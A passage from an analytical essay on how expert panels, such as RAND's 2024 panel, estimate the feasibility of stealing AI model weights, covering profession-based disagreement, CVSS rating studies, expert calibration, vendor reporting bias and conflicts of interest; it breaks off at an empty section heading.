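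Feasibility scores are less similar to these medical ratings, because a doctor who rates an operation does more than predict its results. On another aneurysm panel, nine doctors judged 36 per cent of the indications for surgery appropriate when researchers asked them directly. The same doctors estimated patients' chances of survival with and without surgery. If surgery is appropriate whenever it raises the chance of surviving five years by at least 5 per cent, those estimates made 49 per cent of the indications appropriate. The doctors' direct ratings evidently reflected something besides survival, such as how they valued the risks.

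RAND's 2024 experts had to estimate only the chance that an attack would succeed. Professional values have less influence on such an estimate, so professions might disagree less than they do in medicine. Values still have some influence, because the chance depends partly on whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk, and a retired intelligence officer and a security engineer may have very different ideas about how bold a foreign service is.

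The participants' interests differ too. A surgeon who rates an operation as appropriate defends past decisions and future income, and researchers have studied financial conflicts on medical panels specifically. An operator who rates an attack as easy gains nothing directly. Pride could even lead the operator to rate the attack as harder, if the operator thinks few others could manage it. A defender has a more personal reason to say that an attack would fail, since saying it would succeed suggests that the defender's own work is inadequate. The medical results therefore do not show that operators will exaggerate how easy attacks are.

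The influence of experience should carry over. Shekelle points out that no medical specialty sees all the patients with a given problem. Many patients with heart disease never reach a surgeon, for instance, so RAND wanted internists and family doctors on its panels as well. No profession sees all break-ins either, so honest people from different professions could give different scores even if nobody had anything to gain.

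Clinicians also had far better evidence to limit their disagreement. The back-pain panel received a 32-page review based on 74 sources, including 21 controlled trials of manipulation. No comparable record exists of attempts by states to plant employees in technology companies. Doctors with trial evidence still differed by profession, so security experts without it could differ more. But without that evidence, researchers cannot check who is right the way they did with the English groups.

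Coulter and colleagues could tolerate a year between their panels because the right answer to a question about back pain in 1990 was almost certainly still right in 1991. Attackers, however, adapt. If a published score leads companies to close one route of attack, attackers look for another. Researchers who questioned defenders in one year and intelligence officers in the next could therefore mistake a change in the attacks for a difference between the professions. To avoid this, the two groups would have to answer in the same weeks.

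The medical gaps give a rough guide to what such an experiment might find. A gap of 1.2 points is 15 per cent of the length of a nine-point scale. If defenders and intelligence officers differed by the same share of the probability scale, defenders might put an attack's chance of success at 15 per cent and officers at 30. Replacing half of an all-defender panel with officers would then raise the average by 7.5 percentage points. That could push a score across a nearby threshold, but it is less than half the gap between SaferAI's two groups.

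Detecting a difference of that size would take more specialists than any of the AI security panels had. By a standard rule of thumb, an experiment would need about 13 people from each profession for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 1.2 points, and about 50 from each for a gap of 0.6 points, like the one on the aneurysm panel. This assumes that security experts vary as much as the English clinicians did, and that researchers average each expert's ratings of RAND's five human intelligence vectors. One of RAND's panels had two specialists in this field and the other had three.

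## How security professionals judge attacks, and whether specialists judge better

An experiment of that size could show that two professions give different scores, but not which profession is right. Researchers have tried to find out using easier questions, mostly about single software flaws, where a committee has agreed on a reference answer or somebody has tried the attack and counted the successes. The same studies show how much people in one job disagree, and so how much disagreement would remain on a panel from a single profession.

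### Rating the same flaws

Software testers look for flaws before a product is released, while white-hat hackers look for flaws in finished products and report them, often for a reward. Daniel Votipka interviewed 25 testers and hackers about how they search. The two groups used similar methods but got different results, mostly because their experience differed in breadth. This is a reason to ask possible panel members what range of systems they have worked on, since a job title doesn't reveal it. However, the study relied on people's descriptions of their work and didn't test how well they would rate an attack.

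The best evidence on ratings comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which many companies use to decide which flaws to fix first. A rater answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and whether the attack needs a user to do something, like open a file. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, which falls into a band such as medium, high or critical. FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, intends a flaw to get the same score whoever rates it. CVSS measures how severe a flaw is, not how likely an attack is to succeed, but four of the eight questions are about how hard the attack is.

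In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four flaws each from a set of eight. The participants averaged 12 years in IT security. One flaw, in Adobe Acrobat, takes effect when somebody opens a malformed document. About 60 per cent called this a local attack, which matches the official examples, and 40 per cent called it a network attack, because such files usually arrive by email. Another flaw lets an attacker plant harmful code on a web page. The official answer is that this attack needs the victim to do something, namely visit the page, but only 58 per cent said so. Participants also split about 60 to 40 on whether the damage could spread beyond the flawed component, for all five flaws the researchers checked, and one participant compared people's answers to this question to coin tosses.

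The raters' backgrounds explained little of this. Wunder and colleagues combined experience, training, self-rated expertise and working habits in one regression, which accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in accuracy, or under 7 per cent after a correction for the number of factors. Neither years of using CVSS nor attending FIRST's training courses made a detectable difference. Raters did better if they consulted the official documents while rating, or if they correctly answered seven questions about their contents. About 30 per cent had never read the documents. So many raters understood the attack but disagreed about what the question meant. RAND gave its experts a definition of success, but a phrase such as "directly helps the attacker" leaves similar room for interpretation.

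Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68 per cent of them put at least one flaw in a different severity band. Of the 118 ratings, 51 (43 per cent) changed, 24 down and 27 up. If each rating independently had a 43 per cent chance of changing, 1 − 0.57², or 68 per cent, of people would change at least one of two. This matches the observed share, so the instability seems to have been common to most raters rather than limited to a careless few.

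Differences between professions are also harder to interpret when a person's scores vary over time. If a defender would score an attack differently next spring, comparing one of their ratings with one from an intelligence officer tells us little about how the two professions differ. Such random changes largely cancel out when many people's answers are averaged, but each of RAND's scores may come from fewer than ten people. RAND's rounds of estimates can't show how large the random changes are, because the experts saw tentative scores before revising their own.

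### Students and professionals

Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2020) compared 35 computer science students without security training, 19 students with three or four years of it, and 19 security professionals in *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments*. The professionals had a median of six years' experience and included security analysts, hired testers, IT auditors and members of emergency response teams. None of the 73 participants had used the current version of CVSS. After the same introductory seminar, each had 90 minutes to rate 30 flaws. The researchers left out the question about the spread of damage because even the designers of CVSS found it hard to answer.

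They counted an answer as wrong if it differed from that of the expert committee behind CVSS, so accuracy here means agreement with experts who could themselves be mistaken. The table shows each trained group's odds of a wrong answer (the chance of a wrong answer divided by the chance of a right one) relative to those of the untrained students. If an untrained student is wrong half the time, the odds are 1, and a figure of 0.36 means that a professional is wrong about 26 per cent of the time.

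| Question about the flaw | Security students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| How close must the attacker be? | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Must a user do something? | 1.05 | 0.36 |
| What access rights does the attacker need first? | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| How much secret data is exposed? | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| How much data can the attacker alter? | 0.46 | 0.47 |
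| How badly is the service disrupted? | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Knowing something about security helped on most questions, but it made little difference whether that knowledge came from a job or a degree course. The professionals were clearly better than the security students only at judging whether an attack requires a user to do something, and on that question the security students did no better than the untrained students. Allodi and colleagues suggest that professionals have seen more of how users deal with software, for instance when a warning appears.

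None of the groups consistently gave higher or lower ratings than the others. Changing the mix of professions on a panel shifts its average rating only if the professions err in different directions. The finding is weak evidence about security experts in general, because the researchers did not separate testers from auditors or defenders, and judging a published software flaw leaves experts little room to draw on secret experience.

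Individuals within each group differed a great deal. A person's group, their confidence and the type of flaw together explained 4 to 13 per cent of the variation in errors, depending on the question. Adding differences between individual people and individual flaws raised this to between 19 and 41 per cent.

The professionals' specialities explained some of these individual differences. Thirteen of the 19 filled in a questionnaire about their experience. Those with more than a novice's knowledge of attack techniques had less than half the odds of error on two questions about the attack, how close the attacker must be and the conditions for success, but no clear advantage on the rest. Each extra year of experience cut the odds of error by 14 per cent on whether a user must act and by 20 per cent on access rights, but had no clear effect on the other five questions.

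For a panel on theft from AI developers, this suggests matching experts to attack vectors. It gives less support to a general rule, such as giving offensive operators a third of the seats. An operator's knowledge of network attacks would probably improve the panel's scoring of stolen passwords but do little for its scoring of bribery.

### Judging people

These studies included no insider-threat specialists, and their questions about users are only loosely related to the questions that such specialists answer. To rate the chance of bribery, a specialist must judge how many employees would accept money, which ones, and whether anybody would notice. Technical staff may judge the same employees differently because they have seen different evidence.

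Most employees who show a warning sign of theft can be honest, because thieves are rare. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 steals secrets, and that half of thieves make unusually large downloads beforehand, as do 5 per cent of honest employees. Among 100,000 employees, 50 of the 100 thieves would make such downloads, but so would 4,995 honest employees, so anyone who made them would have about a 1 per cent chance of being a thief. If 20 per cent of honest employees made them, the chance would be about 0.25 per cent.

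An insider-threat specialist may know from court cases what share of thieves make large downloads, and a security engineer who can see everybody's activity knows how common large downloads are. Estimating the chance that someone who makes a large download is a thief requires both figures, so a panel could get more from the two experts by asking each for the figure they know than by averaging their guesses at that chance.

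A comparison of the two professions would be simple to set up. Researchers could give both groups the same fictional personnel files and vary details such as debts, complaints about a manager or downloads at night. This would show what each group pays attention to, but researchers could tell who was right only if the files came from real employees whose later conduct they knew.

### Experience without feedback

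Years in a job should make people better judges if they find out when they were wrong. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, write that experience produces expertise only when it brings immediate and accurate feedback, and that this requires a predictable task. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. A hired tester soon finds out whether an attack worked, but defenders get no feedback on the intrusions they miss.

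*Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks* (Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, 2012) compared expert estimates with the results of attacks in Baltic Cyber Shield, a cyber defence exercise in which a team of 16 attackers tried to break into networks defended by six teams of six to ten people. Before the exercise, the researchers asked participants to estimate the chance that an attacker could run their own program on a defended machine. Participants considered eight scenarios, which varied in whether the attacker was a legitimate user of the service, how severe the flaw was, and whether the machine had a common protection against such attacks.

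Fifteen people completed the questionnaire. They thought access mattered most and the protection made no significant difference. Holm and colleagues could compare the estimates with actual attacks for only one of the eight scenarios, because the other seven did not occur in the exercise. They concluded that experts give fairly inaccurate advice on questions this general. Giving more weight to the more expert participants probably improved the prediction.

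The researchers sent the questionnaire to both attackers and defenders, but none of the 16 attackers returned it, so all 15 answers to a question about attacking came from defenders. Exercises of this kind could let researchers compare both teams' estimates with the same observed attacks, which would be close to what a study of panel composition needs.

Experts can also give the correct score on RAND's scale and still make large errors. Holm and Sommestad (2017), in *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, attacked servers 1,223 times using ready-made programs, which they chose by scanning the machines for flaws. Eight attempts (0.65 per cent) succeeded, all using the same program. An expert who estimated a 10 per cent success rate would be about 15 times too high but would still give the correct feasibility score of 1. In 100 independent attempts, an attacker would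 have about a 48 per cent chance of at least one success at the measured rate, but would almost certainly succeed at the expert's rate.

### Signs of a good expert

Most studies have no measurements of their experts' accuracy, so organisers choose experts by signs expected to go with accuracy, such as seniority or reputation. *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance* (Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, 2014) tested three such signs in four cyber security surveys with 271 participants, measuring accuracy by comparing each person's estimates with actual observations. Experience and self-rated expertise did not correlate significantly with accuracy, but agreement with the other participants did, with an average correlation of 0.41.

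A correlation of 0.41 means that agreement accounts for about 17 per cent of the differences in accuracy, so it is helpful but far from decisive. Agreement also depends on who else is on the panel. In the earlier example of candidate placement, five intelligence officers put a syndicate's chance at 50 per cent and 15 defenders put it at 10 per cent. An organiser who trusted agreement would give the officers less weight because they are outnumbered. With 15 officers and five defenders, the organiser would give the defenders less weight instead. Agreement is a sensible guide when most of a panel has relevant knowledge and people make mostly separate mistakes, but most of a panel may lack the same knowledge about secret state operations.

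Reputation predicted performance little better in a study of other sciences. For *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) held six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal disease control. After short introductions, the participants rated how well they expected themselves and one another to perform. They then answered five to ten factual questions from their field, to which the researchers knew the answers. After the group had seen and discussed everyone's estimates, each person answered again in private.

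The participants largely agreed about who the best experts were. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them was 0.85 across all the workshops, and more experienced people got higher ratings. But the ratings did little to predict who gave accurate answers. The correlation between reputation and accuracy was not statistically significant in any of the six workshops, before or after the discussion.

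Reputation may still be a weak guide to accuracy. Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so a correlation had to be at least 0.4 to 0.55 to be statistically significant. After the discussion, the better-regarded people were closer to the truth in five of the six workshops, although in one of the five the difference was almost zero. The average correlation was about 0.2, half as strong as the one for agreement among security experts. An organiser with no other information would do only slightly better by inviting the senior person.

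Discussion improved average accuracy in every workshop. Afterward, the group's average estimate was about as good as, or better than, the one its best-regarded member had given beforehand, except in one workshop where that member's was slightly better. Experts can therefore learn from each other when they argue in a structured way and then answer privately, which supports RAND's use of workshops. But these groups discussed facts that somebody present might know, such as the results of similar research. A discussion of how often foreign states manage to plant employees may only spread the opinion of the most confident person.

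### Choosing experts by test

If reputation and experience are poor guides, an organiser can test the experts directly. In the best-known method, devised by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, experts answer the real questions along with test questions whose answers the organiser knows but the experts do not. The organiser then weights each expert's answers to the real questions according to how well they did on the test questions.

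For each question, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The expert should be 95 per cent sure that the truth lies above the low value, think it equally likely to lie above or below the middle one, and be 95 per cent sure that it lies below the high one. Over many questions, the truth should fall below the low value 5 per cent of the time, between the low and middle values 45 per cent of the time, between the middle and high values 45 per cent of the time, and above the high value 5 per cent of the time. Cooke's method measures how far an expert's results depart from these shares:

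departure = sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s / p)

Here s is the share of the true answers that fell into an interval, p is the share that should have, and ln is the natural logarithm. The departure is zero if the shares match exactly. To get the calibration score, the organiser multiplies the departure by twice the number of questions and looks up the result in a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that an expert who judges their own uncertainty perfectly would do at least this badly by chance.

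| Test questions | Below the low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above the high value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

The expert in the second row gave ranges that were too narrow, and the truth fell outside six of the ten. An expert could avoid this by giving absurdly wide ranges, so the method also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, and organisers usually give no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a set limit. Even if the second expert's information score were twice the first's, the first would have about 200 times as much weight. The expert in the last row also missed 60 per cent of the answers, but on only five questions, so the result could more easily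 be bad luck.

Security researchers used the method in *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* to combine experts' estimates for 24 attack scenarios, 16 on servers and eight on users' own machines. Burgman and colleagues based their procedure partly on Cooke's work and recommend that organisers test experts routinely. They expected some reluctance, but only one of 124 people refused to let the researchers use their estimates.

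Testing the experts does not remove the influence of panel composition, because somebody has to choose the questions, and two fair, well-designed tests could favour different specialists. On the panel with 15 defenders and five intelligence officers, equal weights give an average of 20 per cent for candidate placement, a score of 1. If the organiser tests everybody on network attacks and each defender earns twice an officer's weight, the average falls to 16 per cent and the score stays at 1. If the test is about closed espionage cases and each officer earns twice a defender's weight, the average rises to 26 per cent, a score of 2.

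Burgman and colleagues say that the questions used to test experts should cover what the experts will have to judge. For RAND's table, this would mean separate tests for ordinary hacking, human intelligence and physical access, with weights that differ by category. Each test would need enough questions to separate good experts from lucky ones. Some experts would also get no weight in some categories, so there would be fewer judgments in which individual mistakes could cancel out.

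### The aluminium tubes

Intelligence agencies have had to decide which experts to trust in cases where the answer later became known. In 2001, Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought they were for centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were badly suited to this and a much better match for a small artillery rocket that Iraq already made. The US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which specialised in conventional weapons, considered them an unlikely choice for rockets because the specifications seemed unnecessarily strict.

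Most agencies sided with the CIA in the official estimate of October 2002, but the Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the tubes. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, and concluded that the tubes were most likely for rockets. In 2004, the Senate's intelligence committee found that the information available before the war already supported that conclusion. A presidential commission in 2005 criticised the army analysts for not looking closely enough at the materials used in comparable rockets.

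There were specialists on both sides of this case, although it is often told as one of specialists whom nobody listened to. The question involved both centrifuges and rockets, and the official rocket experts were wrong about rockets, so leaving each subject to its official experts would have produced half of the mistake. A majority vote among agencies would have given the same wrong answer as the official estimate, and giving more weight to experts who agreed with each other would have counted against the dissenters. Test questions about the materials in other countries' rockets might have exposed the gap in the army analysts' knowledge, if anyone had thought to ask them.

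The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but wrongly accepted, on other grounds, that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. One case also cannot show how often dissenting specialists are right, especially one that is famous because the majority was wrong.

An organiser can't check experts' judgments about the theft of model weights against outcomes, because the few known leaks don't show how often a top-priority state operation would succeed. The organiser could instead test experts on ordinary hacking, with questions based on measured results such as the 1,223 server attacks, or on Mandiant's figures for how long intruders go unnoticed. AI developers could add results from tests of their own networks, and intelligence services could test experts with security clearances on closed cases that the services can't publish.

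Another way to test estimates is to compare them with something measurable that should rise and fall with them. *Experiences from Using Indicators to Validate Expert Judgments in Security Risk Analysis* (2012) describes researchers doing this with experts' estimates of likelihood in a security analysis. For candidate placement, an employer could count the applicants whose identities turn out to be false. If experts called such attempts very rare and the employer found several a month, the experts would need to correct their estimate. A count of zero would prove much less, because an agency that prepares a candidate for years also prepares the identity papers, so the employer might not detect the false identity.

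## Commercial interests of vendors and developers

Test questions can show which experts judge well, but an expert who judges well may still have a reason to give an answer that differs from their judgment. Many of the people who know most about attacks work for vendors, which sell more protection when customers think an attack is likely. Others work for AI developers, which would have to pay for the protection.

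A vendor's employee may score an attack differently from other experts because the firm sees attacks that nobody else sees. The employee may also have absorbed the firm's published reports, which cover only some attacks, or may know that a high score is good for business. Only the last reason is a conflict of interest in the usual sense, and readers cannot tell from the score alone which reason produced it. Documentary evidence exists on all three.

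### What a vendor can see

Large vendors sell threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods) for roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Their licences forbid subscribers to share it, so outsiders can rarely compare vendors. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) were able to compare two market leaders because one of them was an intern at an organisation that subscribed to both. The organisation agreed on condition that they named neither it nor the vendors.

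They compared indicators, which are traces of an attacker such as an internet address, a website name from an email scam or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. The two vendors supplied 420,173 of these between 2013 and 2018, along with 7,308 written reports. For 22 attacker groups that both vendors claimed to track, the average share of indicators that both found was 2.8 per cent for internet addresses, 4.0 per cent for website names and 2.5 per cent for files. The highest share for any group was 21 per cent. When both vendors found the same indicator, the slower one listed it more than a month later on average, though this average is based on only 44 cases.

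The comparison has gaps. The organisation subscribed to only some of each vendor's subject areas. The researchers could match only about 30 per cent of the indicators to a known group, partly because each vendor invents its own names for attackers. But where they had to make an assumption, they chose the one that would make the overlap look larger.

Each vendor may see only a small share of the indicators that exist. Over five months of 2018, the second vendor listed 13 per cent of the first vendor's indicators, and the first listed 1.3 per cent of the second's. If the vendors found indicators independently, the second had found roughly 13 per cent of all the indicators there were to find, the first 1.3 per cent, and the two together 14 per cent. The true coverage is lower if the vendors have similar customers and so tend to find the same indicators, and higher if they specialise in different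 attackers.

Two vendor employees who have tracked the same spies for years may have studied almost entirely different traces. This makes them more useful as a pair, because they are less likely to make the same mistakes, but neither has a good basis for saying how active the spies are.

### What vendors choose to publish

Few experts can read the reports that vendors sell, but vendors also publish some reports for free on their websites. RAND's 2024 team used commercial security reports among its written sources. A bias in what vendors publish could therefore affect people who have never worked for a vendor.

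Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay examined this bias in *A tale of two cybers*. They collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from vendors and 71 from independent research centres. They expected vendors to neglect attacks on civil society, such as activists, journalists and charities, because these victims can't afford expensive protection. Only 82 of the vendors' reports (13 per cent) discussed such an attack, and 22 (4 per cent) made it their main subject. Eight covered the targeted use of commercial spyware, which governments buy to break into people's phones and computers.

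The vendors' reports also concentrated on certain attackers. Vendors linked 40 campaigns against civil society to a state, and 35 of those (88 per cent) to China, Russia or Iran. The independent centres linked six campaigns to those three countries and 11 to others, including Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia. The centres also reported 12 cases of attacks on civil society in Africa, while the vendors reported three, all in Egypt.

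Maschmeyer and colleagues attribute the pattern to vendors' use of public reports to attract customers who pay for private reports and protection. From an interview with a researcher at a prominent vendor, public statements and earlier research, they concluded that vendors therefore prefer to report on new techniques, well-known victims and well-known attackers. The researcher said that an attack must involve something new to make it into a public report. A typical report describes a threat and then a product that deals with it.

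One of their case studies is an operation against Tibetan activists that ran from about January 2016 to July 2017 and cost an estimated $1,000. That is within RAND's budget for an amateur, although the operation lasted far longer than RAND's definition allows. No vendor's report had mentioned it. The attackers collected passwords with deceptive emails, a method that is uninteresting to read about but may also work against an AI developer's staff.

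In another case, five vendor reports described a hacking group without mentioning that it attacked activists, although one report's technical appendix listed a website name containing the words "tibet news". The vendor either did not notice what this evidence meant or did not think it worth discussing.

These findings are evidence of selection, but they don't establish the motive. The researchers acknowledge that counting reports cannot prove a cause and that the independent centres are themselves biased towards civil society. One of the three researchers, Ronald Deibert, directs Citizen Lab, a research centre that investigates attacks on activists, and the case studies start from Citizen Lab's reports. The researchers also recommend more funding for such independent research. Deibert therefore also has an interest in the conclusion, but the researchers published their data, so anyone can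 check the counts.

Bouwman and colleagues found that civil society was the third most common target, after government and finance, in the private reports of the two vendors they studied. Those vendors evidently saw many attacks on civil society and told their paying customers about them. The two may not be typical, but if they are, the bias in public reports arises mainly when a vendor decides what to publish. An employee with access to the private reports would then be a better judge than an outsider who reads only the public ones.

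AI developers are wealthy and famous, so vendors have a strong incentive to publicise attacks on them. Vendors' neglect of charities therefore matters less here than their preference for new techniques and well-known spies, which may lead readers of public reports to overrate ingenious attacks by states and underrate cheap, familiar ones. What vendors publish could also affect RAND's list of attack vectors, because a method with no public record of success was included only if the experts supported it.

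Zeltser, an industry commentator, defended the vendors in Cybersecurity Dive, arguing that a firm may reasonably cover what it knows best and that publicly funded organisations should fill the gaps. Maschmeyer told the same publication that public reports are still a rich source, as long as readers remember how much is missing.

### Exaggeration without a motive

An estimate can also be far too high when nobody has anything to gain. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, showed how this happens when researchers ask the public how much money they have lost to online crime. The researchers multiply the losses that people report by the ratio of the population to the number of respondents:

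estimated national loss = (population / respondents) × total of reported losses

In a survey of 1,000 people from a population of 200 million, each dollar of reported loss adds $200,000 to the national estimate, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion.

Most people lose nothing and a few lose a great deal, so the estimate of total losses depends on a handful of answers. If 2 per cent of the 1,000 respondents are victims, and losses are as unequal as wealth in the United States, one of those 20 victims will account for about half of it. Nobody checks whether that person remembers correctly or is telling the truth.

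Mistakes also raise the total more than they lower it. A victim who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500, but there is no limit to how much they can overstate it. In a 2006 survey by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, two answers out of almost 5,000 would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate. One of them was a claim of $999,999 for stolen intellectual property. The agency removed both and estimated the cost of identity theft at $15.6 billion, compared with $47 billion in 2004 and $54 billion in 2008. Including them would have brought the 2006 figure to about $53 billion, close to the other two estimates, which may therefore include a few answers of the same kind.

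Some expert panels have the same weakness, such as SaferAI's ransomware panel when it estimated the damage per attack. If eight of nine experts estimate $100,000 and the ninth estimates $10 million, the mean is $1.2 million but the median is still $100,000.

RAND's experts estimated probabilities, so one extreme answer has less effect. For attacks that rarely succeed, however, experts can still overestimate by much more than they can underestimate. If the true chance is 5 per cent, an estimate can be at most 5 points too low but up to 95 points too high. If six of eight experts correctly say 5 per cent and two say 95, the average is 27.5 per cent, which is a score of 2. A score that seems too high for an unlikely attack is therefore weak evidence that a vendor was promoting its products.

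Florêncio and Herley also cite other researchers who say that vendors and the police have a vested interest in reporting too much or too little. A police force may want a larger budget, and a government agency may prefer that nobody knows how often attackers got in. Florêncio and Herley work for Microsoft, which sells security products, and their conclusion that the loss figures are untrustworthy is unlikely to help sell those products.

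### The withdrawn ransomware paper

In April 2025, a research group at the MIT Sloan School of Management published a working paper on AI and ransomware. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI drove 80 per cent of the more than 2,800 attacks analysed. Two of the four authors worked at MIT Sloan. The other two worked for the security firm Safe Security, one as its co-founder and security chief and the other as a threat researcher. The title page gives all four affiliations.

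The 80 per cent figure comes from 2,272 attacks out of 2,811. Both numbers come from two of the paper's tables. One lists eight ransomware groups that Siegel and colleagues considered users of AI, and the other gives the number of attacks by ten groups in each year. The table below combines them, using the 2024 numbers. Its last column describes the source that the paper cites beside each group's name.

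| Ransomware group | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as using AI | Source cited beside the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes | US government advisory |
| Play | 340 | No | |
| Akira | 314 | Yes | Website that predicted AI attacks in 2025 |
| Medusa | 199 | No | |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes | US government advisory |
| ALPHV | 155 | Yes | US government advisory |
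| Cactus | 93 | Yes | Security firm's article |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes | Security firm's article |
| FunkSec | 74 | Yes | Security firm's article on the group's use of AI |
| All ten groups | 2,811 | 2,272 | |

The eight groups' attacks add up to exactly 2,272, so the researchers appear to have counted every attack by a group as an AI attack if they believed the group used AI. They could therefore have counted hundreds of a group's ordinary attacks as AI attacks because it once asked a chatbot to translate a ransom note. The total of 2,811 is exactly the number of attacks by the ten groups, so it leaves out every other ransomware group. If other groups had carried out another 2,811 attacks, the share would have been 40 per cent even with this generous count.

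The evidence about the groups was also weak. Gooding (2025), in *Security community slams MIT-linked report claiming AI powers 80% of ransomware*, pointed out that none of the cited CISA advisories mention AI. The four groups for which the report cited such an advisory account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks. Without them, 565 attacks remain, or 20 per cent of all the attacks studied. Siegel and colleagues also cited a Microsoft article and an online list of attackers who use AI, so they may have had other grounds for including some of the four.

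Specialists also criticised the paper for including malware that had been inactive for years and for not explaining how the researchers knew that an attack involved AI, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont thought that the paper resembled marketing more than science. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as saying that companies that investigate break-ins find that attackers still mostly use stolen credentials and known flaws in unpatched equipment. Marcus Hutchins, another security expert, mocked the paper's methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*.

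MIT Sloan withdrew the paper. It kept the accompanying blog post but gave it a more neutral title about the role of AI in cyberattacks, as Techzine reported.

Beaumont also alleged that several MIT academics, including the lead author, sat on Safe Security's advisory board and that the paper did not disclose this. Critics noted that the firm sells an AI product for the problem the paper describes. The paper urges executives to adopt AI in managing cyber risk, which would suit such a firm. All the errors described here pushed the estimate upwards, as one would expect if commercial interest had influenced the work. But researchers convinced that AI is transforming crime could make the same errors without any financial interest, and nothing in the paper shows which explanation is right.

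The figure had about half a year to spread before the criticism. In September 2025, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) presented it to security professionals as the result of comprehensive real-world data. An expert with no connection to Safe Security might have read that article and then raised an estimate on a panel about AI and ransomware, even if the panel had excluded vendors.

### A vendor among the authors of the RAND report

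Dan Lahav, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, is chief executive of Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models for their developers. A note at the front of the report lists his affiliation as Pattern Labs, the firm's earlier name, and the other five authors as RAND staff. According to the front matter, gifts from RAND supporters paid for the work, but RAND does not name the donors.

Lahav's firm, Irregular, could benefit if developers and governments believed that attacks on AI companies are feasible, because more of them would want testing. It also gains standing from the report, which it presents on its website. Readers of RAND's report could take these interests into account, but not all readers of press coverage could. When VentureBeat interviewed the researchers about an earlier version, it introduced Lahav as an AI researcher and did not name his firm.

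There is no evidence that this interest affected the scores. An effect was possible, because the authors had some freedom in turning comments into numbers. But the scores combine the opinions of 32 experts, and the five RAND authors and two peer reviewers could have objected to a distortion.

Six of the interviewees came from the security industry. If all six had raised their estimates by 20 percentage points for commercial reasons, the average of 32 answers would have risen by 3.75 points. For an attack that only eight people commented on, three of them from the industry, the average would have risen by 7.5 points. Either increase could move a score from 1 to 2 if the average was already close to the threshold.

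A commercial interest should also affect scores for some attacks more than others. A firm that tests software gains if experts think software flaws are easy to exploit, but has little to gain from a high score for bribery. Comparing a vendor's scores across attacks would not show whether this interest biased them, since people who work on software flaws also know more about them. It would be better to compare a vendor's current employees with people who did the same job but have left the industry, who have the knowledge but no longer earn a living from the product. This comparison would still be imperfect, since former employees may own shares or hold a grudge.

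### The developers' own staff

Fourteen of RAND's 32 interviewees worked for frontier AI companies. Their employers would have to pay for stricter protection, which may have given these interviewees a reason to call attacks difficult. If all 14 had lowered their estimates of an attack's chance of success by 10 percentage points, an average of 24 per cent would have fallen to just under 20, and the attack's score from 2 to 1, so fewer companies would have needed measures against it.

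But a company's interest and an employee's interest can differ. Eight of the 14 were senior security staff, who may get larger budgets and teams if their managers believe attacks are likely. The other six held other senior positions, and some of them may have cared more about how fast researchers could work. If the eight had raised their estimates by 10 points and the six had lowered theirs by 10, the average would have risen by only 1.4 points, so the biases of all 14 would have nearly cancelled out.

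RAND thanks Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, by name as one of its experts. He told VentureBeat that he spent almost half of his time thinking about how to protect the file that holds the model weights. Anthropic spent more on protecting that file than on any other security task. His work gives him detailed knowledge of what an attacker would have to do, but also a professional stake in the belief that the file is in danger.

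Clinton said Anthropic worried less about losing valuable property than about dangerous technology spreading. Anthropic sells access to its models, so it also has a commercial reason to keep the weights secret, and the two motives are hard to separate. But he also thought governments should regulate the most advanced models first, including Anthropic's. Such a rule would cost his employer money, so this statement is more credible than one that served its financial interests.

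People with the opposite view have commercial interests too. In the same article, an engineer at Hugging Face, a company that distributes openly available models, argued that openness makes software more secure. The chief executive of Lightning AI, which maintains a widely used open-source tool for building models, said it was too late to stop model weights from spreading. Both firms depend on developers who share their work. Replacing Anthropic's staff with theirs would substitute one commercial interest for an opposing one.

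An expert's interest in lower costs may not affect their feasibility scores. For example, a developer's employee could accept that bribery is feasible but still argue that a measure against it is impractical.

Like vendors, developers choose what to publish, and outsiders do not know which attacks they have decided not to announce. Anthropic's public accusation against three Chinese firms may be accurate, but the company competes with those firms and benefits if governments act against them.

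### What a panel would lose

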